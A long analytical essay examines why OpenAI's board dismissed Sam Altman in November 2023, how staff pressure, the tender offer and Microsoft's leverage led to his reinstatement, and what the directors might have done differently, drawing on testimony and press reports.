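Shear had considered the offer for only a few hours, and he was trying to calm the staff and OpenAI's partners. Still, he had made the board's support for commercializing OpenAI's models a condition of taking the job, and the directors would have gained little by misleading him about something he would discover within days. In a later interview, he said he saw no significant difference between Altman and the board over how soon advanced AI would arrive or how dangerous it would be, but acknowledged that he could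 not know what anyone was thinking.

D'Angelo's vote is especially hard to explain as an objection to OpenAI's pace, because his company's product Poe depended on models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner is the most likely of the four to have wanted more caution, since her October paper compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's. But Sutskever disliked that paper enough that he at one point supported removing her from the board. They could have both wanted to dismiss Altman even if they disagreed about how OpenAI should release its models.

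In mid-2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to prevent AI from disempowering or destroying humanity. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team got only about 1% to 2%, according to Tech Brew. Directors who thought OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety would have had good reason to cite this shortfall, yet it is not among McCauley's six incidents. They may not have known about it, since the pledge was only a few months old when they acted.

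### Trust in the person directing the technology

The directors' explanations fit the third claim best. In her testimony, Toner listed Altman's pattern of behavior on honesty and candor, his resistance to oversight, the concerns that two of his senior managers had raised, and "his manipulation of board processes". None of these is an opinion about a model or a release date. Toner told The Wall Street Journal that the decision was about a lack of trust, not AI safety. According to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*, the goal of the firing was to make the company "more able to achieve its mission".

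McCauley linked trust in Altman to AI safety more directly. She had been cautiously optimistic about OpenAI's structure when she joined the board, but it worked only if the company's leaders kept the directors informed. She testified that doubts about the board's oversight of the for-profit business were growing just when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher", The Mendocino Voice reported. On this account, she could have had a safety reason to remove Altman without thinking any existing model was dangerous, as long as she expected that a later one might be and doubted that he would tell her.

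Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes similar worries among people close to Altman, who privately questioned whether he could be trusted to lead a transformative technology as well as a company. Sutskever's testimony is more ambiguous. He said in his 2025 deposition that whoever is in charge of AGI will most likely be "very good with the way of power", and that choosing that person will be much like choosing between politicians. He clearly thinks about who will control the technology, but this was his view in 2025, and most of his 2023 memo reads like a complaint about management.

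### How the denials and the allegations fit together

WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board, seems to have ruled out a safety motive. It found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development, according to the summary OpenAI published. It blamed a loss of trust instead. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, cited this finding in response to Toner's podcast interview, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Yet four of McCauley's six incidents, including the test in India and the legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo, relate to safety.

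WilmerHale and McCauley can both be right. Suppose an airline's chief mechanic reports that a plane passed an inspection that never took place. The airline might dismiss the mechanic even if the plane is in perfect condition and everyone agrees on how often planes should fly. The dismissal would still be about safety, though not that plane's, because the airline relies on the mechanic's reports to keep its other planes safe. Schizer, the governance expert whom Musk's side hired, applied the same reasoning to OpenAI. He told the jury that if Altman had released a model without a safety review and falsely said it needed none, the board could not accept that, even if the model proved safe.

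Shear's denial that the firing was over a "specific disagreement on safety" also doesn't rule out a dispute about whether Altman told the truth about a model's safety review, since the two sides could have agreed completely about how safe the model was. Taylor's reply missed Toner's main point, which was about honesty: she had accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. The finding Taylor quoted is strong evidence against the claims about a discovery and about the pace of development, provided that OpenAI accurately summarized the review behind it. It doesn't explain why the loss of trust mattered so much to the directors.

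### The same conduct at an ordinary software company

One way to approach whether disagreement over AI safety caused the firing is to ask whether the same four directors would have dismissed the chief executive of an accounting software company if he had launched a major product without telling them, owned an investment fund they did not know about, misreported which security reviews the products had passed, and tried to push out two directors.

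The technology a company builds could affect whether its board should dismiss the chief executive, even if nobody has disagreed with him about any product. Let p be the chance that he will mislead the board about something important, L the harm if he does, and C the harm from dismissing him. A board that weighs only these should dismiss him when p × L is greater than C. Suppose p is 0.3 and C is 10. If the worst likely outcome is a damaging security failure, with L at 20, the expected harm is 6 and the board should keep him. If the company may build something that endangers a great many people, with L at 100, the expected harm is 30 and the board should dismiss him, though his conduct is the same in both cases.

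The firing was about candor if the directors would have dismissed the accounting executive too, and safety was then only the subject of some of the disputed statements. If they would have kept him, the dangers of AI were a necessary cause of the firing, even though Shear and WilmerHale were right that the decision did not result from a disagreement over product safety.

Toner's comments point toward dismissal in both cases. She called being unable to believe the chief executive "a completely unworkable place to be in as a board", which would be true of any board. The directors also underestimated C. WilmerHale found that they did not expect to destabilize the company, and Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". If they had put C at 5, they would have had to dismiss even the accounting executive. Their willingness to act therefore does not prove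 that they were thinking about catastrophe.

McCauley's testimony supports the opposite conclusion, and the voting rule strengthens that evidence. Altman's removal needed all four votes, so the dangers of AI were a necessary cause if even one of the four directors would have kept the accounting executive. That seems more likely than not. Boards seldom dismiss the head of a company growing as fast as OpenAI was in 2023, and without the fear of what Altman might hide later, waiting or ordering a proper investigation would have looked much more attractive. But an ordinary software company also has stockholders, who would have resisted the dismissal, whereas OpenAI's directors owed their duty to its mission. A nonprofit that made ordinary software would be a fairer comparison, and its board would have had more freedom to dismiss a chief executive over a lack of candor alone.

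The best evidence would be what the four directors wrote to one another in autumn 2023, before they had to defend the decision. If they discussed what Altman might conceal about a more capable model, McCauley's explanation would apply to all four. If they wrote mostly about Murati's complaints and the attempts to remove Toner and D'Angelo, the firing would look much more like an ordinary breakdown between a board and a chief executive. The board's email would also show whether the directors ever received a letter about Q*. D'Angelo's reasons would be particularly useful, because he ran an ordinary software company and could say whether he would have tolerated the same conduct there.

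## From dismissal to reinstatement, 16 to 22 November 2023

### The plan for the dismissal

The four directors signed the document ending Altman's employment on Thursday 16 November, and nobody else had the legal right to stop them. They had done little to find out what would happen next. Field and Lopatto reported that Toner testified the directors did not ask Microsoft or any other investor or customer for input, and did not look at Altman's or Brockman's personnel files. Sutskever said in his deposition that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. In court he also complained of "legal advice that wasn't very good", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

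The directors could have put Altman on leave while someone questioned the people named in Sutskever's memo. They could then have brought him back if the evidence proved unreliable or the staff rebelled. But Altman would have known they might fire him, and the directors were sure he would use the time to work against them.

Their plan depended on Murati, but they told her only that evening that she would be running the company the next day. They had some reason to expect her support. She had supplied most of the screenshots, and Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). But by her own account, she had wanted Altman to stay despite her complaints about his management. Apparently she never firmly promised the directors that she would defend the dismissal to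 the staff. Asking her to do so before they signed would have been the easiest way to discover that the plan might fail.

### The announcement on 17 November

On Friday Murati phoned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman he was dismissed. Scott wrote to colleagues that she sounded "like she had been run over by a truck", according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit.

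The directors told Altman of his dismissal at noon in California. He testified that he warned them that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos, and said, "this is a terrible way to execute it." They answered that it was too late to stop the post. They could still have delayed it for a day to prepare the staff and Microsoft, but Altman might then have announced the news first, in his own words.

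In the statement, which OpenAI (2023) published on its website, the directors wrote that they had concluded after a "deliberative review process" that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They said this had hindered them in exercising their responsibilities and that they no longer had confidence in him. They called Murati "uniquely qualified" to serve as interim chief executive and said they expected a "seamless transition" while they searched for a permanent one.

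The directors also announced that Brockman would step down as chairman but keep his job and report to the new chief executive. Removing him from the board had probably let them act without a meeting. Brockman resigned from the company that night, as did head of research Jakub Pachocki and a handful of other researchers.

Sutskever defended the decision at a staff meeting at 2 p.m., where employees asked him about a coup. He gave them no examples of what Altman had done. Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to say they would resign.

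### Why the directors gave no examples

Nadella had learned of the dismissal only minutes before Altman did. According to Courthouse News, he testified that a director should have called him beforehand because Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner". Afterward he asked the directors what incidents the phrase "not consistently candid" referred to and got no answer. The phrase alone "just didn't sort of suffice", he testified, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*, which quotes CNBC. He called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city".

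The directors had no legal duty to explain themselves to Microsoft. Bad legal advice may partly explain their silence. Sutskever did not say what the advice was, but lawyers who fear a defamation suit usually tell their clients to say as little as possible. The directors also had to protect a source, since they could hardly describe the screenshots without pointing to Murati, who was now running the company. Toner testified that Murati "seemed totally uninterested in telling her team" that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in the dismissal.

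Neither reason ruled out a confidential briefing. On Sunday Murati wrote to Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons", and Shear checked their reasoning before he took the job. The directors could have given Nadella a similar account, with the launch of ChatGPT and the ownership of the Startup Fund as good examples, because they knew about both without Murati's help. Nadella might still have opposed them to protect billions of dollars, but he could no longer have said that they had no reasons.

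The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI* that the dismissal failed because the board refused to explain it and Murati refused to support the board. He thinks the dismissal would have stood, and Murati could have become the permanent chief executive, if the people behind it had been open about their reasons from the start and had otherwise acted competently. He may be right, but he is too confident, because employees were also about to sell shares in a tender offer, an arranged sale to investors, and the dismissal put that sale at risk whatever the board's reasons.

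### Altman's campaign to return

The directors were talking to Altman again within a day. When Nadella texted him at 7:42 on Saturday morning, Altman answered that he was on a call with the board. The Verge reported that day that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and let him return, but had missed a deadline for doing so. According to The New Yorker, Altman insisted several times that everyone who had supported his removal had to leave.

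These talks failed, but they still weakened the directors' position, because employees and investors who might have accepted a final decision could now see that it was open to negotiation. On Sunday Altman complained to Murati that the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". He had an interest in believing this, but the board's willingness to negotiate gave him some grounds.

Altman testified that he was "in this like fog of war" after the dismissal. He went to Brockman's house to work out how to stabilize OpenAI and, although very angry, was willing to come back under different conditions. He has also claimed that he was going to accept the dismissal until others fought back. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* points out that The New Yorker's reporting differs. In the magazine's account, Altman went home to San Francisco and planned his return with a legal team, communications consultant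 Chris Lehane and Airbnb chief executive Brian Chesky. Lehane encouraged him to use social media, and Chesky sent a journalist negative information about the board.

According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that others had told the board Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup". Altman may well have had doubts while his friends organized. Late in the weekend he texted Murati that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps", though this could also have been a bargaining tactic.

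OpenAI's executives also pressured the board. Sutskever described a meeting at which they told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent, and Sutskever thought she had put it even more directly. She had a legal point, because the directors owed their duty to the mission and not to the company's survival, but it was a disastrous thing to say to people whose work was at stake.

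Her answer could have helped the board in one respect. If all four directors had been willing to lose the company, the staff would have had no leverage in threatening to quit. Murati told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits", but that was not true of Sutskever, who testified that destroying the company at that point was "definitely" not consistent with the mission.

### Murati's three days as interim chief executive

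Murati ran OpenAI from Friday until Sunday night and was in contact with both sides. Field reports that she and Altman exchanged 78 text messages over 14 hours. She told him what the directors were thinking, and he told her that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to a "configuration" that he and Nadella had rejected. She would not sign the board's Sunday statement, which called the dismissal "the only path to advance and defend the mission".

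The texts also indicate that she had rehired Altman and that D'Angelo knew. She had no power to make Altman chief executive again, so this could not undo the dismissal, but it showed the directors that the person they had chosen to lead the company was working to bring him back.

Toner testified that Murati was unwilling to stay on as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and did not seem to understand that her own support would legitimize it. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." McCauley thought Murati had lost her nerve when the employees revolted. Murati's explanation is that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

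Murati's position is more consistent than her critics allow, since a person can complain about a manager without supporting his dismissal. Her silence about her own part in the dismissal is harder to defend. She was the first to sign the letter in which staff complained to the board that it had replaced her "against the best interests of the company". If Toner is right, Murati had not wanted to keep the job on the terms available.

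### The talks about merging with Anthropic

With Murati unwilling to stay and the other executives threatening to resign, the directors considered putting Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI researchers, in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that on Saturday or Sunday Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and that the discussions lasted "extremely briefly".

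Sutskever and Toner gave different accounts of who started the talks and who wanted a merger. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. He said that he was very unhappy about the idea, that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and that Toner was the most supportive. Toner publicly called this part of his testimony false. In a post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*, she denied that she had made the call happen and disputed that the other directors had supported a merger.

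According to reports from the time, the board made the approach. Two people briefed on the matter said the directors had asked Amodei about replacing Altman and possibly merging the companies, and that he declined both, according to TechCentral's *OpenAI board ‘approached Anthropic CEO about merger’* (2023). Palazzolo, in *Anthropic Goes It Alone*, described the merger as part of an effort to persuade him to take Altman's job. If so, the directors may have wanted Amodei more than his company, which would help explain their disagreement over a "merger". Toner testified that appointing him was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", which is milder than the enthusiasm Sutskever remembered but is not opposition.

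OpenAI's lawyer also had Sutskever confirm that Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, the former OpenAI director whom Toner knew through Open Philanthropy. The connection might explain how the two sides could reach each other quickly, but it doesn't show who called first.

It is also unclear why the talks ended. Sutskever said he did not know what the obstacles were. One likely obstacle was Microsoft, whose 2019 investment gave it approval rights over major decisions, including any merger. The directors could appoint Amodei on their own authority, but if those rights still applied in 2023, they could not merge the companies without the consent of Microsoft, which wanted Altman back.

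### Shear's appointment

By Sunday evening the directors could accept Altman's terms, keep Murati, the interim chief executive, who was working for his return, or find an outsider. They chose an outsider, Emmett Shear. Murati told Altman that they wanted a new chief executive in place that night and that it would be "rando twitch guy". When he asked how things were going, she answered, "Directionally very bad." Field places this exchange at about 2:30 on Monday morning, which seems too late for a decision Murati still expected "tonight". The time may be in Universal Time, which would make it 6:30 on Sunday evening in California.

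The directors had the authority to appoint Shear and gained a leader who was not Altman's ally, but he had no standing with the staff. He promised an investigation into the dismissal. Nadella responded the same night by publicly offering Altman, Brockman and their colleagues jobs at Microsoft.

The directors might have done better to spend Sunday negotiating something like the settlement they accepted two days later. They still had all four votes, and most of the staff had not yet signed the letter. But a deal needed Altman's agreement too, and he had just turned down D'Angelo's proposal.

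### Sutskever's reversal

On Monday 20 November Sutskever signed the employees' letter demanding that the board resign, and said publicly that he regretted his "participation in the board's actions". When Murati texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign", he asked whether it was "for real this time".

Sutskever gave his reason in his deposition: "Because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed." He had avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first that Microsoft planned to take in Altman and the staff, so he may not have understood how serious the situation was until Monday. He also had about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares, by Heath's calculation from a text message about the cost of buying out employees. He testified that he was not worried about losing them. His vote to dismiss Altman doesn't prove that he was indifferent to the money, because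 he had not expected the vote to endanger the company.

Sutskever's change of mind did not reverse the dismissal. Four directors remained, and under the 2016 bylaws a decision at a meeting of all four needed three votes. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could therefore keep Shear in office without Sutskever. He could block any further unanimous written consent, but the other three could have removed him from the board with their own signatures. They had the formal authority to hold out indefinitely, although almost all of the company's employees might have left.

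The vote count also gave Toner and McCauley some bargaining power. Sutskever and D'Angelo had only two votes between them, so Altman could not return unless Toner or McCauley voted for it or resigned.

### The settlement

On the morning of Tuesday 21 November, Altman told Nadella and Scott that he had "a positive update, ish". Shear was talking to the directors, and the parties were discussing a board of five. During the day, Altman asked Microsoft's executives for their views on possible members. He eventually proposed three directors: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Altman would be chief executive without a board seat, and Taylor would handle the investigation.

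Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, objected that Altman's future would then depend on Summers, whom he called "smart but so mercurial". Altman was willing to take the chance. He wrote "it's bullshit but i want to save this" in a text thread that GeekWire later published with fewer redactions. OpenAI announced the agreement that night.

| Period | Chief executive | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| Until 17 November | Altman | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
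| 17 to 19 November | Murati (interim) | Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
| 19 to 21 November | Shear (interim) | Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
| After the agreement | Altman | Taylor (chair), Summers, D'Angelo |

Altman got his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The fourth, D'Angelo, stayed, although Altman had wanted all four gone. Brockman returned to the company, but neither he nor Altman regained his board seat. Altman also accepted an internal investigation into his conduct before the dismissal, as Fortune (2023) noted the next day. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026) reports that the departing directors had made an independent investigation a condition of leaving.

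Toner and McCauley gave up the decision to dismiss Altman, which they could no longer enforce, in return for a board without him and a chance that someone else would examine their evidence. The benefit to them depended on the new directors. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial about Altman, who had proposed him for the board before the crisis. She recalled that D'Angelo had interviewed Taylor at the time, and that Taylor himself had raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict.

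## The staff letter and the threat to resign

On Monday 20 November 2023, most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter of demands to the board. They complained that the way the directors had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board had damaged the company and its mission. According to Fung at CNN, they also accused the directors of giving too little evidence for their charge about Altman's candor and of negotiating in bad faith. *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, from InformationWeek, quotes the employees' account of the weekend's talks, in which OpenAI's executives suggested that the directors resign in favor of a qualified board, but the directors replaced Murati instead.

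The signers demanded the resignation of every current director, the appointment of two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and the return of Altman and Brockman. Otherwise, according to the text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, they "may choose to resign" and follow the two men to Microsoft, which had promised a job to every OpenAI employee. They then wrote that they would do so "imminently" unless the board met their demands. An employee could sign the letter as a promise to quit or only as a warning. D'Angelo kept his seat and Hurd did not get one, yet the staff stayed, so Altman's return was probably the demand that mattered most to them.

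The employees also wrote that the directors had called the company's destruction consistent with its mission. Toner had made that remark, and she later described the pressure she was under. According to Fortune, a lawyer had told her that Altman's dismissal might bring OpenAI down and that she would breach her duties as a director if she did not resign immediately. Employees who knew the remark only from the letter had reason to think the whole board was willing to let the company fail.

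### Organizers and signatures

Altman knew about the letter before the directors received it. In the text messages that Field describes, he asked Murati whether it was time to send it, and she answered that it "wouldn't matter". Murati, the first to sign, called it "our petition" in a text to Microsoft's Kevin Scott. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, wrote that she understood one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped draft it, but she named no source. If she was right, employees signed a letter that people with money at stake had helped write, though the employees may still have meant all of it.

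Employees also campaigned publicly for Altman over the weekend, posting hearts and repeating the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people". The posts showed each of them how many others supported him.

The published signature counts differ mainly because reporters counted at different times. Reuters' *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* (2023) gave about 500, plus Murati, Sutskever and chief operating officer Brad Lightcap. Zahn's *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit* (2023) reported nearly 600 names on the copy that ABC News obtained. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reported more than 700 by Monday afternoon, and Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* later gave more than 737. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*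 (2023), a Financial Times story, gave 747 by the end of the day. The often-quoted figure of 745 is consistent with a count taken just before that, and Field's "more than 750" also covers the following days.

OpenAI had about 770 employees, so the share who had signed rose from roughly 65% to 97% by Monday night, leaving about 23 who had not. Shontell's total of about 700 employees was too low, based on the later counts.

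### When a threat to quit is credible

A board can usually ignore one employee who threatens to leave. It has to take a large group seriously if the company cannot replace them, they have somewhere to go, and each expects enough of the others to leave too.

OpenAI could not have quickly replaced hundreds of people who knew how its models worked. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) described how rivals were already recruiting them. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries, and Mustafa Suleyman of the start-up Inflection publicly invited them to join his company. Murati asked Nadella for a public statement of support so that OpenAI would not lose researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Musk.

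Microsoft's offer was for everyone, while offers like Benioff's were for researchers, who could have found other jobs anyway. A recruiter or an office manager could therefore make the same threat as a leading scientist. Microsoft's offer also let the staff leave together instead of scattering among competitors.

The expectation that others will leave can be self-reinforcing. Each departure would have made OpenAI a worse place to work and its shares worth less, so even employees who would otherwise have preferred to stay might have wanted to leave if many of their colleagues did.

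Sociologists use threshold models to describe decisions of this kind. Suppose that a company has 770 employees, and that each will sign a letter once a certain number of colleagues have signed:

| Number of employees | Signatures they need to see first | Total after they sign |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 300 |
| 250 | 300 | 550 |
| 200 | 550 | 750 |
| 20 | They never sign | 750 |

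Only 20 people, less than 3% of the staff, would sign without seeing anyone else do so, yet 97% end up signing. If one of those 20 decides not to sign, the count stops at 19, because the next 80 people are waiting for a twentieth signature. The letter then has 731 fewer names, even though opinion in the company is practically the same.

At OpenAI, some of the early signatures would have influenced employees more than others. An employee who would otherwise have waited for 100 colleagues to sign might have signed after seeing only the names of Murati, who had been interim chief executive until the night before, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal.

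The model shows that a few early signers could have led nearly everyone else to sign, but the total would have been the same if all 750 people had felt strongly. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing when each person signed and which names they could see at the time. The newspaper counts are little help because the letter already had about 500 signatures when reporters first saw it.

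### The tender offer

Employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was leading a tender offer for their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Shontell reported that the offer was due to end at the beginning of December and that the buyers had not yet wired the money. She thought the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman.

An employee with shares worth $1 million at that price might have planned to sell half of them. If Altman returned and the sale went through, the employee would have $500,000 in cash and $500,000 in shares. If the sale collapsed and OpenAI lost half its value, the employee would have only $500,000 in shares, which might be hard to sell. If most of the staff left, the shares might be worth almost nothing. The stake and the fall in value are hypothetical, but employees did face this kind of risk.

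Employees had a good financial reason to sign the letter but not to carry out the threat, because anyone who left for Microsoft would have lost the chance to sell shares in Thrive's offer, unless Microsoft made up the difference. For those thinking mainly about their shares, the best outcome was for the board to give in before anyone had to resign. Thrive's offer went ahead after Altman's return.

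The directors dismissed Altman a few weeks before employees were due to receive their money, which gave employees a financial reason to oppose the dismissal. Waiting until December would have removed that reason, but Thrive would then have paid a price based on Altman staying when the directors knew he was not. Thrive would have had good reason to complain, and perhaps to sue. Waiting would also have given Altman more time to find out.

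### Other motives

The lack of an explanation is the best-documented motive for signing, because the signers put it in writing. Sutskever had given them no examples on Friday, and by Sunday night the board had replaced the interim chief executive too. Even an employee who did not admire Altman could conclude that the directors were unfit to run the company. But this was also the most respectable complaint available, and someone worried mainly about a share sale would have been happy to sign it.

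Loyalty to Altman played a part. Many employees liked him, and he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he personally approved every hire. But Murati and Sutskever also signed, even though their complaints about Altman had helped persuade the board to dismiss him. Signing the letter therefore didn't necessarily mean that someone trusted Altman.

Belief in the mission is harder to assess. Employees could sincerely think that a working OpenAI would do more for humanity than a ruined one. Sutskever testified in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would serve the mission, but that this was not such a case. However, the signers were threatening to take their work to Microsoft, a company with stockholders and no nonprofit board above it. Anyone who cared above all about OpenAI's charter should have been uncomfortable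 making that threat, unless they were confident they would never have to carry it out.

In her May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. She had an obvious interest in this explanation, since it makes the revolt look less like a rejection of the board. Fear of Altman is also a weak explanation for the first signatures, though it is more plausible for the last hundred. Early on Monday, Shear was in charge, Altman had a new job at Microsoft, and the directors had the legal power to punish anyone. By evening, nearly everyone had signed, Altman might well come back, and the 23 or so employees who had not signed would have been easy to identify.

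Some employees may have signed because of peer pressure, even if they did not fear for their jobs. The Irish Times reported that staff had pressed Sutskever over the weekend to change his position. If they were willing to press a co-founder and director, junior engineers who hesitated probably felt pressure too. Some people may also have signed because they assumed that colleagues closer to the events knew something they did not.

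Fear that the company would collapse overlaps with several of these motives. Sutskever repeated at trial that he had signed to try to save OpenAI, according to Ortutay and O'Brien, and Murati has defended her conduct in similar terms. Both had reason to prefer an explanation that made them look responsible, but it is believable. The same fear would have given Altman's admirers, his critics and people waiting to sell their shares a reason to sign. It was probably the most widely shared motive, although nobody can say how many signers had it.

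### What a signature cost

Signing the letter took a few minutes and did not commit anyone to resign. After the first few hundred names it was also fairly safe, because the board could not dismiss most of the company. Resigning would have meant giving up a job and perhaps a great deal of money, and far fewer people went that far. A handful left with Brockman on the first day, and dozens more announced their resignations after Shear's appointment. Most of OpenAI's staff only had to threaten to leave, whereas the supermarket employees who restored their chief executive in 2014 had stopped work.

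OpenAI's managers also gave staff a reason to wait. Late on Monday, Anna Makanju, the vice president of global affairs, wrote to staff that "intense discussions" to reunite the company were under way and would resume in the morning. She acknowledged that being patient could feel impossible and told them there was a plan. Staff who had threatened to leave "imminently" could now keep working without appearing to back down.

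The letter is strong evidence that hardly anyone at OpenAI was willing to side with the board in public, but poor evidence that the staff thought Altman had been honest, because the directors had not told them what he was supposed to have done. It also combined several questions, so an employee who wanted new directors but had doubts about Altman could not endorse only part of it. A secret ballot with separate questions about the board, Altman and moving to Microsoft would have been much more informative, and might have produced quite different majorities on each.

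Six months later, OpenAI seemed less united. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, recalled that the company had been "a model of unity" when hundreds of people threatened to quit. By the time of the article, it was losing senior people, including Sutskever, and facing new questions about AI safety. Those who signed the letter in November may still have been sincere, since people who disagreed about how OpenAI should be run could have agreed that they did not want it to collapse that week.

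The Irish Times, citing a person with direct knowledge of the negotiations, reported that on Monday the directors were prepared to test whether employees would really quit. They were right to suspect that many would not. But if only one signer in five had meant it, about 150 people would have left, and if those were the researchers who trained the models, OpenAI would have struggled to stay competitive. Their departure could then have led others to leave. The directors could test the threat only by letting people leave, and they could not count on getting them back.

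## Microsoft's and the investors' hold over OpenAI

The employees' threat to resign put more pressure on the board because Microsoft had promised jobs to the whole staff. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but had no seat on the board that dismissed Altman.

### Dependence, ownership and control

A company depends on a supplier or funder if losing it would do serious harm before the company could replace it. Ownership is a claim on a company's profits and value, and often comes with votes. Board control is the power to choose most of the directors. OpenAI's investors had a large claim on its profits but no say in choosing its directors.

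Microsoft's claim was the largest. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board gave a target return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, about seven times the money, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn wrote at the time that OpenAI was in essence "lending the company to Microsoft" until it had earned enough to pay Microsoft back (repeated in Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both*). Kahn's description is fair as to where the profits would go, but the nonprofit kept the right to set OpenAI's strategy and run its business.

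Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), opened an investigation in December 2023 because it suspected that Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI during the crisis. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) distinguishes material influence, such as an ability to veto proposals, from de facto control, the ability to determine a company's policy without a majority of the votes. Microsoft acknowledged having material influence over OpenAI since 2019. OpenAI at first denied even that, but later described potential levers that Microsoft had over five critical inputs. The published decision omits the list for commercial confidentiality.

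The CMA concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. That conclusion does not settle how much power Microsoft had in November 2023, because the CMA was judging the partnership after OpenAI had won more freedom to buy computing power elsewhere. The crisis itself is better evidence that Microsoft lacked control at the time. Microsoft could not prevent Altman's dismissal, and the directors held out against his return for four days. Microsoft also offered OpenAI's staff new jobs, which it would not have needed to do if it had controlled the company.

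### What Microsoft could withhold

The 2023 contracts that the CMA describes prevented OpenAI from simply moving to another supplier. OpenAI had to run all its models and services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, and buy dedicated supercomputers from Microsoft. But the contracts also required Microsoft to build and deliver those supercomputers, so cutting OpenAI off might well have put Microsoft in breach.

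On the Saturday after the dismissal, Forbes reported that investors planned to work with Microsoft to threaten lawsuits and the loss of computing power (Oreskovic, 2023, *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*). There is no good evidence that Microsoft threatened to cut off computing power. It had built OpenAI's models into its own products, and Nadella testified that he was trying to assure Microsoft's customers that their service would continue (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). The directors still had to consider how OpenAI would manage with a supplier that wanted them removed.

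Microsoft also still owed OpenAI money. Its financial filings show that it had paid $11.6 billion of a promised $13 billion by the end of September 2025, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*. If the $13 billion is the total agreed by January 2023, at least $1.4 billion, and probably much more, was unpaid in November 2023. These figures do not show when each payment was due or whether Microsoft could legally have stopped paying.

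The licenses protected Microsoft in a different way, by giving it exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, apart from OpenAI's own right to use it and an exception for AGI. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported that Microsoft had also gained the right to place 20 employees inside OpenAI. Microsoft could therefore keep selling products based on the existing models if OpenAI collapsed. In a podcast interview with the journalist Kara Swisher, Nadella had described Microsoft as "below them, above them and around them". He told the jury that he was talking about the technology, which would not disappear if OpenAI did.

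Microsoft could do OpenAI great harm, but only by damaging its own AI business, because a license to existing models would not give it the next one. Nadella testified that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" by leaving much of its core AI development to the smaller company, according to GeekWire.

Microsoft's formal rights were of little use that week. GeekWire reported that Microsoft could in effect veto major decisions because it had contributed 85% of the investors' money when it made the 2019 agreement, but the decisions GeekWire lists don't include choosing a chief executive.

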